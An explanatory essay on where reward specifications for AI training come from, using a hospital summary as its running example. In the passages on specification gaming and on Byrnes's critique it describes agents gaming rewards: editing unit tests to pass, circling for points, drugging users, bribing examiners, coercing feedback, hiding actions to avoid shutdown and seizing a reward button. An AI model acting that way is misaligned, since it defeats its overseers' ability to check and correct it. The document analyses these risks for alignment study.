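# Where AI reward specifications come from, and what human feedback does when there is no ground truth

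## What a reward specification is and when ground truth is missing

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. The system attempts a task, gets a number, called the reward, that rates the attempt, and changes so that highly rated behaviour becomes more likely. Engineers have used it to train programs that play backgammon and Go, robots that walk and, more recently, the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. In a board game, the reward comes from the rules, with plus one for a win and minus one for a loss. Most of what people want from a language model has no such rules for scoring it, so somebody must decide what will count as good and put the decision into a form that a computer can apply. That form is the reward specification, and it may be a formula, a set of software tests, a model fitted to people's judgements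 or a page of written criteria.

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to turn a forty-page medical report into a one-page summary for the patient. The report contains blood results, drug doses, letters from three specialists and, on page 31, a radiologist's note about a small spot on the lung. The spot is unrelated to the reason for admission, and the radiologist recommends another scan in a year. Given an afternoon, a good doctor could tell a decent summary from a poor one, but training requires a single numerical score for each of many thousands of summaries.

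### Policy, reward and return

The policy is the system in training, seen as a rule for choosing actions: for each situation it gives a probability to everything the system might do next. For a language model, as Liu, in *Reward Learning*, a set of course notes, explains, the situation is the prompt plus the text written so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the episode ends when the response is complete. A reward function is a rule that gives a number to what the system does. The return is the total reward over an episode, usually with a discount on rewards that arrive late. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write it as

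$$R(\tau) = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h \, r(s_h, a_h)$$

Here τ is the episode, H is its number of steps, and s and a are the situation and the action at each step. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all the episodes the policy might produce.

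Language models often receive a reward only once, at the end of a response, so the sum is a single score r(x, y) for a response y to a prompt x. In the hospital's case, x is the report and y is the summary, and training adjusts the model to raise the average score of its summaries.

It does so in small steps. The model writes some summaries, the reward function scores them, and an update to the model's internal weights makes the high scorers more probable and the low scorers less so. In the simplest method of this family the update follows

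$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

where J is the average score, π the policy and θ its weights. The term after the reward is the direction in which to move the weights to make y more likely. The reward itself enters only as a multiplier, which sets how far to move and, if it is negative, reverses the direction. Nothing in the calculation depends on how anyone arrived at the number. It would run just as smoothly on scores from a panel of doctors, from a spell-checker or from a pair of dice.

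Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, built an experiment on this property. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, repeatedly with the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts per run, changing only the prompts and the source of the reward. The reward came from a rule that compared the final answer with a reference answer, a small model that made the same comparison, or a reward model. The reward model, a network trained on preference judgements, scored the whole response without seeing a reference answer. On mathematics prompts the choice hardly mattered. Accuracy on a standard test rose from 71.6 per cent to 79.8 with the rule and to 78.8 with the reward model. On questions from a wider range of subjects, replacing the answer-checking model with the reward model raised the win rate on a benchmark of open-ended conversation from 35.1 to 47.8 per cent. Another language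 model decided who won those conversations, so the gain depends on its judgement. Neither answer-checking source could be used for ordinary chat prompts, which have no reference answers.

So a better learning algorithm cannot answer the question of where the reward should come from. It can only raise whatever score it gets.

### Objective, specification and behaviour

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), a theoretical paper on when maximising reward can express a goal, considers a setting in which a designer has the preferences and a separate agent learns from a reward signal the designer provides. Three things can then differ from one another: the intended objective, which is what the people training the system want from it; the specification, which is whatever they use in training to define what counts as good; and the system's resulting behaviour.

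*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) calls these the ideal, the design and the revealed specification, and illustrates them with a robot that has to move a mug. In the ideal specification, the robot puts the mug in the right place within a certain time and breaks nothing. The design specification might reward the robot for keeping its distance from other objects and penalise it for slowness or for a misplaced mug, using distance as a substitute for a direct penalty on breakage. The revealed specification is what the robot does in a real kitchen, which may be the first sign that distance was a poor substitute.

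A proxy is a specification viewed as an imperfect stand-in for what the designer wants. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) represents the designer's preferences over outcomes as a true reward function r*. Because r* is usually too complex to write out exactly, the agent optimises an approximation, r̂. Where the two differ, training can produce reward hacking. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call this specification gaming and describe it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification without achieving the intended outcome.

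A formula from *RDA* (2026), a paper on automating reward design, brings out how indirect the whole business is. A designer has an instruction I. A learning algorithm L takes an environment E and a reward function R and returns a policy. A score S measures how well the policy's behaviour fits the instruction. The designer's problem is to find

$$R^\star \in \arg\max_{R} \; S\big(L(E, R),\, I\big)$$

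The designer chooses only R, and L produces the behaviour. The formula also assumes that S is given. That seems reasonable for a robot with a mug, since somebody can watch the robot and judge how it did, but much less so for the patient's summary. If the hospital could easily compute S for every summary, it could use S in training and most of the design problem would disappear. If doctors and patients cannot agree on S, no fact determines which R is best.

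A system can also fail to pursue a correct specification. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, describe an agent that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, it could earn this reward by following an expert agent, shown in red, that visited them in that order. After training, the researchers replaced the expert with an agent that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The first agent still followed competently, and collected negative reward. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The reward function was correct, but the training situations did not separate "visit the spheres in order" from "follow the red agent". *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives an example closer to language models. A system trained to predict whether code is correct, with labels that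 are never wrong, may learn to predict either correctness or what the human engineer would say. Both policies are optimal on the training data, and they differ only on code designed to fool the engineer.

### Checkable, costly-to-check and judgement-dependent tasks

Ground truth is a correct answer or score that does not depend on the judgment of a human rater or a grading model. How much trouble a reward specification causes depends a good deal on whether the task has a ground truth and whether anyone can obtain it in time to use it.

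A task is checkable if the result can be tested by a procedure that everyone accepts. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on the reinforcement learning of language models, gives the standard cases of checking a mathematical answer against the known result and running tests on a software patch. With such a check, people don't have to demonstrate how to reach the answer, since the model can try its own approaches and training can reinforce those that succeed. The figures in the patient's summary are also checkable. If the report gives a daily dose of 5 mg and the summary gives 50 mg, anyone who compares the two will find the error, as will a fairly simple program.

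The spot on the lung is harder to check. A summary that leaves it out reads no worse than one that includes it, and may read better because it is shorter and less alarming. The omission matters if it causes the patient to miss the second scan and, with it, a treatment that would have worked. Whether that happens is a question of fact, but the answer comes a year or more too late to use in training. In a costly-to-check task like this one, a correct answer exists, but raters cannot see it, cannot afford to establish it, or will learn it only later.

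Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, distinguish outputs that are too difficult for any human to judge from outputs that a few experts could judge if there were fewer outputs or each took less time. The hospital's problem is partly the second kind, since a doctor who reads all forty pages can spot most serious omissions, but no hospital will pay for that ten thousand times. Expertise is also narrow. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) observes that as tasks get harder, a specialist in one field, such as cardiology, may be unable to correctly answer a question that crosses several. The paper instead collects a weaker judgement that specialists can still give, which is that a particular option is wrong.

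Choosing what the summary should emphasise is a judgement-dependent task, meaning that no accepted fact, apart from people's judgement, settles what counts as good. The summary might open with the operation, which went well, or with the spot, which is probably nothing. It might give a small risk a sentence or a paragraph. One patient wants every number, and another wants to know what to do on Monday. A rough test separates this from the previous case. Suppose two conscientious doctors had unlimited time, the full report and a true account of everything that will later happen to the patient. They should then agree on whether the omission did harm, but may well still disagree about how the summary should open.

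Researchers more often draw the line elsewhere. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, contrasts crisp tasks, on whose answers experts reliably agree, with fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus. Anyone can check the answer by looking, even though nobody can write down the rule for recognising a bus. Other fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise because human judgement about them is systematically flawed. But judgement can only be flawed if there is something for it to be wrong about, as there was in the paper's historical example. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, and gave it up only after the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's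 special relativity in 1905. The question was hard to check, but it had an answer all along. Judging the opening of the patient's letter is a fuzzy task too, yet there may be no right answer for the doctors to miss.

The word "fuzzy" therefore covers two problems that need different remedies. More time, better experts or better tools bring raters closer to the truth about the omitted scan, but they do not settle the matter of emphasis, where somebody has to decide whose judgement counts. The alignment researcher Jan Leike refers to both problems within a few sentences of the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Leike assumes that "the ground truth is out there somewhere", then grants that the tasks in question might not have one crisp, correct answer. One of Leike's examples, whether a human came to harm during a long series of an agent's actions, has an answer, while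 another, which of two replies is better, may not.

Experimenters also use "ground truth" more loosely, for a reference standard, which is a measure used in place of ground truth to tell whether training helped. In one of Ye and Benton's experiments, which trains a model to write short stories, the "ground truth reward" is a score out of 100 from a stronger language model, Claude Opus 4.1, acting as the human expert. When that model graded the same work repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of four to five points. These scores work well enough for comparing cheap supervision with expensive supervision, but they can't establish that the stories got better in any sense beyond that model's grades.

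A checkable reward does not make the task itself checkable. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) notes that creative writing and summarisation have no verifier for quality, and proposes training on a game instead. The environment secretly makes one participant a spy. Participants earn reward for identifying the spy, which the environment can verify exactly because it assigned the role, and for performances that attract few votes of suspicion. This ground truth concerns who the spy was, so somebody still has to judge the summaries to find out whether skill at the game carries over to writing good ones.

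The patient's summary contains all three kinds of task at once, and training needs one number for the lot. The obvious course is a weighted sum:

$$r = w_1 \cdot \text{figures} + w_2 \cdot \text{completeness} + w_3 \cdot \text{emphasis}$$

Even if the hospital measured each part perfectly, the weights would remain a judgement, because nothing in the report determines how many clumsy openings equal one wrong dose. Accuracy is easy to measure, but if the hospital dropped the two awkward terms and rewarded accuracy alone, a summary with no figures would score well because it contains no wrong ones.

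### Four sources of specifications

People contribute to every reward specification, even when a machine does all the scoring, but the abilities they need vary. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that demonstrations are useful only where people can perform the task well, whereas feedback on a system's attempts requires only that people can evaluate them. A model can also take over part of the judging. Liu notes that replacing human preferences with model-generated ones changes the source of the labels but not the learning algorithm. People then influence the specification by choosing the model and giving it criteria.

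| Source | What people supply | What the machine computes |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and measurements | A formula, a test suite or a set of reference answers | The result of applying the rule to each output, such as the share of figures that match the report |
| Observed behaviour | Examples of people doing the task, such as summaries that doctors have written | A reward function under which that behaviour would count as good |
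| Comparisons | Verdicts on which of two outputs is better | A reward model that predicts such verdicts and scores new outputs |
| Written criteria | A description of a good response, often a rubric with weights | A language model's grade on each criterion, combined into one score |

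## Rewards computed from rules, tests and measurements

The simplest way to supply a reward is to write a formula and have a computer apply it to everything the system does. People use their judgement beforehand, when they decide what the formula will count, and nobody reviews the individual outputs. That one decision may determine the rewards for millions of attempts.

### Hand-written rewards

In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained agents on a collection of video games that included CoastRunners, a motorboat race. Most players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race, and included the game in an internal racing benchmark. The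 trained agent found a lagoon where three targets reappeared after being knocked over. It circled there, timing its laps to knock them down each time they returned, while it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track. Its average score was 20 per cent above that of human players, and higher than any boat could reach by completing the course normally.

The score worked well enough for people because they know what a race is and mostly want to win it, but the agent was rewarded only for points.

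Krakovna and colleagues describe the targets as a shaping reward, which is a reward for intermediate steps that makes a long task easier to learn. A boat that steers at random may never reach the finish, so a reward that arrives only there would teach it nothing. Shaping can change which policy is best, though, unless the designer makes it "potential-based". To do that, the designer assigns every situation s a number Φ(s), such as the distance the boat has covered along the course, and pays the agent for changes in that number. The bonus for moving from one situation to the next is γΦ(s_{h+1}) − Φ(s_h), where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole episode the intermediate terms cancel:

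$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h \big[\gamma \Phi(s_{h+1}) - \Phi(s_h)\big] = \gamma^H \Phi(s_H) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If Φ is zero at the end of every episode, the total bonus depends only on where the boat started, so no route earns more of it than another. A boat that goes in a circle loses on one part of the lap what it gained on the other. The CoastRunners targets lack this property, because a boat keeps the points from each hit and can return for more without losing any. A potential-based bonus doesn't change which policy is best under the underlying reward, so it helps only if the designer already has the right reward for finishing.

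The OpenAI researchers suggested several ways to avoid such errors. An agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom would head for the finish, or people could rate a few of its runs. The agent could also learn from many similar games that races usually reward finishing, although the researchers warned that it might also learn that driving off the road brings only a small penalty, and then apply that lesson where the consequences are serious. A later method, inverse reward design, treats the written reward as evidence of what its author wanted. All of these methods add information about the intended objective that the score leaves out.

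### What makes one reward better than another

The researchers could see that the CoastRunners score was a bad reward because they had another standard in mind, finishing the race, and could compare the agent's behaviour with it. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, made a definition out of this kind of comparison. Take a learning agent A, a set of reward functions that it could use, and a distribution P over the environments in which it ought to do well. Put the agent into an environment E with a reward function r, let it learn for its whole lifetime, and record everything that happens as a history h. A separate fitness function F gives each history a score. The optimal reward function is the one with the highest expected fitness:

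$$r^{*} = \arg\max_{r} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\big[\, F\big(h(A, E, r)\big) \,\big]$$

The agent learns from r and has no access to F. Because F covers the agent's entire lifetime, including its early mistakes, a reward function that speeds up learning can score higher on F even if it rewards things that have no value in themselves.

Singh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated animal in a six-by-six grid divided by walls into four rooms. Food is in one corner and water in another, and which corners they occupy varies between environments. Eating keeps the animal from being hungry for one time step. Drinking relieves its thirst, which then returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The animal cannot eat while thirsty, so it cannot stay beside the food indefinitely. Its fitness rises by one for each step on which it is not hungry, and drinking does not raise fitness directly.

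The agent learned by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the future reward from each action in each situation. Its reward could depend only on whether it was hungry and whether it was thirsty, which gives four combinations. The researchers tried 3,240 ways of assigning values between −1 and 1 to the four, and gave the agents lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best reward function was this one:

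| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The obvious reward would copy the fitness function, with one value for being fed and another for everything else. Many of the alternatives beat the best reward of that kind, and every one that did so penalised thirst while the agent was hungry. In the winning function, the penalty is the difference between −0.01 and −0.05, or 0.04. Larger penalties did worse, since an agent that gains too much from drinking does not eat often enough. (The lower row seems to favour thirst, but the agent is so rarely fed that Singh and colleagues set those cases aside.)

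Given unlimited time, Q-learning would find the best policy for any reward, so an agent rewarded only for eating would eventually learn to seek water. But the agent's lifetime is finite, and the small penalty for thirst saves it from having to discover the link between water and food from scratch. In a companion experiment, the agent had to open boxes to get food, and in one version the boxes held no food for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best of about 54,000 rewards in that version penalized hunger slightly less beside a half-open box than elsewhere. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes and were ready to eat as soon as food appeared.

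In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer treatment of the same framework, Singh, Lewis and colleagues note that hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and that monkeys will press a bar to look out of a window. Children explore so soon after birth that they have had little chance to learn that exploring leads to food. Evolution probably built in a reward for exploring, because ancestors who explored left more descendants.

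This is a good account of where a reward comes from if a fitness function already exists. In nature, the fitness function is reproductive success, which nobody chose. In the experiment, the researchers chose it when they decided to count the steps without hunger. If they had counted the steps without thirst instead, the same search would have returned a different reward, which could equally be called optimal. An engineer who uses the method also has to choose a fitness function. The hospital could search for a reward function this way only if it already had a score for its patient summaries.

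### Verifiable rewards

For some tasks, a computer can score the result directly against the final standard. When engineers train language models with rewards computed this way, they call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

Suppose a mathematics problem has the known answer 42. The model writes eight solutions, each with its own working. A small program picks out the final answers and compares them with 42, scoring each solution 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Say that two of the eight match. In a common version of the method, the program then subtracts the average score for that problem from each individual score:

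$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j$$

The average here is 0.25, so each correct solution gets an A of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. The weight update makes the two correct solutions more likely and the other six less likely. If all eight solutions had passed, or all eight had failed, every A would be zero and the model would learn nothing from them, which is why engineers look for problems that the model solves only some of the time.

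When the score is 0 or 1, the average reward is the proportion of attempts that pass, so training optimizes only the pass rate. The working earns the same credit as the answer, so a solution that reaches 42 through two mistakes that cancel out gets the same 0.75 as one with correct working.

People supply the problems and the checker, and the model generates the attempts, so a modest amount of human work can support a lot of training. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, started from around a hundred thousand formal proofs. *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, by the reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton, reports that it then generated a hundred million more by trial and error with a formal proving system.

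A proof checker is about the best source of reward available. It is a program, such as Lean, that reads a proof written in a formal language and checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. Errors cannot cancel out, because one invalid step makes the whole proof fail. A proof can earn reward even if no person can follow it. Silver and Sutton point out that AlphaProof learned to prove theorems quite differently from human mathematicians.

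A valid proof scores 1 whether it is illuminating or unreadable, and whether the theorem is a famous conjecture or a triviality. People still have to choose which theorem to state and then state it correctly in the formal language, which is easier to get wrong than it sounds. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. A mathematician who copies a conjecture from paper without allowing for this may end up with a statement that is false, or one that is true for an unintended reason, and Lean will accept a correct proof of the unintended version. The checker guarantees only that the proof proves the formal statement, so people who understand both the formal statement and what the mathematician meant have to judge whether the two match.

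Unit tests, the usual way to check code, guarantee much less. A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. Suppose the hospital wants a function that converts doses from milligrams to micrograms, and writes tests for 1, 5 and 50 mg. Code that multiplies by 1,000 passes. Code that only stores the answers for those three doses also passes, though it fails on a dose of 2 mg, as does code that multiplies correctly but copies each patient's name into a public log, because no test checks the log. If the model can edit the test files, it can pass even more easily by replacing the tests with a line that always reports success.

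More tests would catch the three-fact program, and keeping the tests out of the model's reach would block the last trick. But tests only sample what the code might have to do. To cover every case, programmers can write a formal description of what a program should do and have a proof checker confirm that the program meets it. Somebody still has to write that description, and if it doesn't mention the log, a program with the leak can pass the proof checker.

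### Checkable and open-ended work in 2026

A reward that a program can compute is practical to use on a vast scale, so one would expect models to improve fastest on tasks that have such rewards. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a widening gap between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

Before the rise of language models, reinforcement learning systems equalled or beat people at backgammon, Go and StarCraft II, which all run in a simulator with a clear reward. Silver and Sutton observe that this success did not extend to open-ended problems, where there are many possible rewards and none seems well defined.

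Part of the gap may come from measurement, because progress is hard to demonstrate without an agreed score. Even with a reliable checker, a model may not learn by trial and error, because it learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails.

### Rewards from measurements of the world

Most tasks that people want done have neither a reference answer nor a proof, but many have measurable consequences. In 2025, Silver and Sutton proposed using those measurements as rewards. They object that human raters usually judge an output before anyone has acted on it, as when an expert approves a health assistant's advice that no one has yet followed. They call this prejudgement and argue that it limits performance, because an agent cannot learn a better strategy that its raters don't recognise as better.

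"Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues that rewards should be "grounded", meaning that they come from the agent's environment after it has acted. A health assistant could learn from the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, a language tutor from exam results, and an agent designing a new material from simulated measurements of the material's strength. People can also provide grounded rewards. A user who tastes a cake and reports that it was good is judging the result of the recipe, whereas a chef who only reads the recipe and predicts a good cake is prejudging it.

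Under this proposal, the hospital could base the reward on whether the patient returns for the second lung scan. No rater can tell that from a summary, but the hospital's records will show it a year later. This delay fits Silver and Sutton's expectation that agents will learn over months and years. Attendance alone would be a poor reward, however, because the summaries that brought in the most patients might also be the most frightening.

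Silver and Sutton recognise that a single signal will not do for a general-purpose assistant. They suggest that the reward function should itself be a neural network, which takes in the agent's dealings with the user and the environment and puts out a number. Given the goal "improve my fitness", the network might combine heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken. Given the goal of learning Spanish, it might return the exam result. The user also says from time to time how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts the network. The arrangement has two levels, which one can write as

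$$\pi_\varphi \in \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \, r_\varphi(g_t)\Big], \qquad \varphi^{*} \in \arg\max_{\varphi} \; U(\pi_\varphi)$$

Here g stands for the measured signals, φ for the weights of the reward network and U for the user's feedback. At the lower level, the agent π learns to increase the combined signals. At the upper level, the system searches for the combination that most satisfies the user. Because the sensors provide data constantly and the user gives feedback only occasionally, a small amount of human feedback can guide a lot of learning.

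This has the same structure as the hungry and thirsty agent. The combined signals are the reward, and the user's satisfaction replaces fitness. Silver and Sutton note the connection in a footnote, where they describe user feedback as the possible overall objective and the other signals as an intrinsic reward that serves it. Their proposal answers the question the 2009 experiment left open by taking the standard for judging rewards from users, who give it in small amounts and after the event.

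They also expect this arrangement to allow mistakes to be corrected. If an agent began to turn everything into paperclips, the standard example of a badly chosen goal, people would show concern and the reward network would change before much damage was done. They compare this to people revising the targets they set for one another when they notice someone gaming them, and add that it does not guarantee perfect alignment.

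### Byrnes's objections

Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on aligning reinforcement learning agents, published a detailed reply within weeks, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025). He agrees that powerful future AI will probably learn largely from experience, but argues that the proposed rewards would not make it do what users want.

If the fitness goal counts steps registered by a wearable tracker, an agent can raise its reward by taking the tracker off the user and fixing it to a paint shaker. If the goal counts sleep, the agent can drug the user. An agent with the goal of teaching Spanish over five years might bribe whoever runs the exam. Adding more signals does not help if the agent can raise each one in a similar way. Byrnes expects user feedback to have the same problem, since a sufficiently capable agent could force or manipulate the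 user into giving good reports. The reward network would then be choosing its combination of signals from what Byrnes calls a "100-dimensional snake pit", in which every option is bad.

Engineers currently fix such faults by changing the reward and training again when they notice, for example, that the boat is circling the lagoon. Byrnes expects this to work for a while and then fail, because an agent that plans well enough will foresee that people may switch it off or alter it, and will plan around that, for instance by hiding what it is doing. Rewarding only short-term results would reduce the danger, but it would sacrifice the long-range planning that Silver and Sutton regard as a main attraction of their approach.

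In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes attributes the problem to rewards that depend only on outward behaviour and the state of the world. An observer who penalises lying can in practice penalise only the lies they catch, so training does not distinguish a penalty for lying from a penalty for getting caught. Byrnes thinks human social instincts work differently, because a person can feel ashamed of a lie that nobody has discovered, but he does not claim to know how to build the equivalent. Another follow-up, *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), attributes part of the difficulty to reward functions being written in code rather than natural language. This is less true now that developers have language models grade outputs against written criteria. However, Byrnes had already argued in the original post that a learned component inside the reward function changes the form of gaming but does not eliminate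 it.

One commenter on the post thought that ordinary human feedback would deal with the lurid examples. An agent early in training would be too weak to coerce anybody, so people would disapprove of its first clumsy attempts and it would learn not to try. The commenter thought the agent was more likely to learn a complicated stand-in for reward, which would go wrong in strange ways in unfamiliar situations. As a better example of gaming, the commenter suggested an agent that produces what people think is good, such as a convincing research proposal that it does not expect to work. Byrnes replied that a learner that explores well does not stay bound by its first lessons. For example, a chess program learns early on that losing its queen is bad, but still discovers the queen sacrifice later.

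The analogy has some merit, but it assumes that the agent keeps exploring coercion after people punish it. A chess program can try a queen sacrifice a million times without consequence, but people are likely to switch off an agent that threatens its user even once. Persuasive but wrong proposals seem a likelier problem than coercion in the near term. They are still worrying, because an agent needs no special power over people to write one.

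Another commenter argued that developers would have to solve the problem anyway, because an agent that games its rewards is not much use. It would write papers that only look good and code that does not run, so companies would have to fix this before they could build anything very powerful. Byrnes thought they could get by with something cruder, a reward button. The owner asks the agent to earn, say, a billion dollars, and presses the button only once the money is in the bank and the owner has checked that nothing is wrong. The owner need not understand the agent's methods, just as people can tell that an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. Byrnes thought this would work until the agent became able to seize the button.

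The commenter objected that keeping a person in the process gives up most of the value of automation, and Byrnes answered that the person does nothing until the end. But Byrnes conceded that the button would not produce sound research on AI alignment, because the owner would reward whatever arguments the owner found convincing, and long-running disagreements among experts show that bad arguments about alignment can convince people. The commenter thought that checking a solution is usually much easier than finding one.

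Some tasks can be checked in time, while others remain difficult to check. An umbrella is easy to judge because it gets used in the rain. Grounded rewards can greatly extend the range of checkable tasks, to include any task whose success or failure eventually has a measurable effect. They don't cover a research result whose flaw nobody notices.

A commenter, speaking on behalf of somebody sympathetic to Silver, accepted that the sketch is insufficient but assumed there would be time to improve it before AI systems can do irreparable harm. Byrnes answered that nobody knows whether the problem has a solution. Neither side has experiments to settle this. Byrnes's catastrophic predictions depend on an agent that plans exceptionally well, keeps learning after release and gets nearly all of its motivation from reinforcement learning. Byrnes explicitly did not extend them to the language models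 of early 2025, which took most of their behaviour from human text. The paint shaker example does not require such an agent. A tracker measures its own movement, and an agent of quite ordinary ability could exploit this, as the boat in the lagoon exploited its targets.

### How much judgement remains

Silver and Sutton's proposal would save a great deal of human labour, because experts would not have to grade each piece of advice. The agent could also discover things that experts' prejudgement would rule out. If an unfashionable exercise routine lowers people's heart rates, the agent can learn to recommend it even if every trainer on a rating panel would have marked it down. For tasks such as finding a stronger alloy, where the measurement is close to what people want, a measured reward may be most of what anyone needs.

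When a reward for health or education is computed from measurements, much of the human judgement goes into choosing and interpreting those measurements. A low resting heart rate is a sign of fitness, but beta blockers also lower the heart rate, so somebody must decide whether the reward should account for medication. They must also decide how to weigh an hour of sleep against a thousand steps, and whether to consider the user's health next week or in ten years, which may favour different advice. The reward network could learn some of this from the user's feedback, but that feedback is also a human judgement and has its own weaknesses. For example, a user may be very happy with an exercise routine that is slowly damaging their knees.

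Several of the signals on Silver and Sutton's list are already human judgments. An exam result depends on what examiners chose to ask and how they marked the answers. Likes and sales record what people thought of something, often before they had much experience of it. An agent that learns from exam results is learning indirectly from human prejudgement, with the examiners as raters, and the syllabus may bring back the limit on the agent's performance that Silver and Sutton wanted to remove.

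User feedback can change how the network weighs the signals it receives, but it cannot add new ones. Suppose someone is learning Spanish to talk to a grandmother in Seville, and the designers have provided only exam results, hours of study and vocabulary scores. Each time the learner reports being dissatisfied, the network can adjust the weights, but none of these signals measures the conversations with the grandmother.

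## Inferring a reward from what people do

The tutor's designers could have found out about the grandmother by watching the learner, who skips vocabulary practice every Sunday to telephone Seville. Inverse reinforcement learning, a problem Ng and Russell posed in 2000, uses behaviour in this way. It searches for a reward that would have produced the observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. Nobody has to write the reward down, and people can reveal wants they would never have thought to list.

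Inferring a reward from behaviour is more useful than copying the behaviour when circumstances change. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes an experiment in which a simulated four-legged ant learned to walk from demonstrations. When the researchers disabled two of its legs, the version trained by imitation failed completely, but a version that had inferred a reward from the demonstrations learned to crawl. Economists infer preferences for a similar reason. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, so past behaviour gives little direct evidence of what Danes would do under a lower one. Economists can use an estimate of what Danes value in a car to predict this.

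### From behaviour to reward

Suppose a navigation company has records of many car journeys and wants to know what makes a route good. It lists some features of a route, such as minutes, hills and miles of coast road, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. It guesses the weights, computes how drivers with those weights would behave, and compares the simulated journeys with the real ones. In the maximum-entropy method, which has largely replaced earlier ones, the weights θ then move in the direction

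$$\nabla_\theta \log L(\theta) = \hat{\mu} - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t f(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

Here L is the probability the model gives to the recorded choices, f is the list of features, and μ̂ is the average total of each feature in the real journeys. The last term is the same average for the simulated drivers. If real drivers climb fewer hills than simulated ones, the weight on hills falls. The process ends when the averages match. An early version correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of Pittsburgh taxi drivers' routes in data that had not been used to fit it. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a reward with 360 million parameters, and improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

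To simulate the drivers, the company needs an assumption about how people get from a reward to an action. If it assumed that they always take the best route, a single detour would rule out every reward under which the detour was worse. Researchers usually assume instead that people are noisily rational, so that the probability of an action rises with the exponential of its value:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\}}{\sum_{a'} \exp\{Q(s,a')/\sigma\}}$$

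Q(s, a) is the value of action a in situation s, including the later rewards it leads to, and σ sets the amount of noise. If one route is worth 3 and another 2, a driver with σ = 1 takes the better one about 73 per cent of the time. With σ = 0.25 the figure is 98 per cent, and with σ = 10 the driver chooses almost at random.

One can read the noise in two ways. In some of the machine learning literature it represents mistakes. Economists derive the same formula for a person who makes no mistakes but has reasons that the observer cannot see, such as a parcel to drop off on the way. The two readings fit the data equally well and disagree about whether the driver on the slower road went wrong. (A rater who picks the better of two outputs is also making a choice, and Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, finds a related ambiguity between what raters value and what they notice.)

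### Rescaling, too few environments, and unknown irrationality

Some ambiguity in the inferred reward does no harm. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change the order of preference. Under the noisy model, a person who is less random than the observer assumes looks like a person with larger rewards. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the resulting loss grows at most with the square of the error in the assumed noise, so a small error causes very little loss.

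A more troublesome ambiguity comes from watching people in only one environment. A designer can add a potential-based bonus to a racing game without changing the best route, so an observer cannot tell whether a person's own reward contains one. The reward r̂(s, a) = log π(a|s) fits any behaviour perfectly by giving more reward to the actions people take more often, but it does not predict what they would do if a bridge on their route closed. More data of the same kind does not settle the matter, because several rewards can fit equally well even with unlimited data, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

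Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or in one environment under two different discount factors, is enough to recover the reward up to a constant. For example, we learn more about a driver's preferences if we see them take the coast road both when the motorway is empty and when it is jammed than if we only see them drive in the same traffic.

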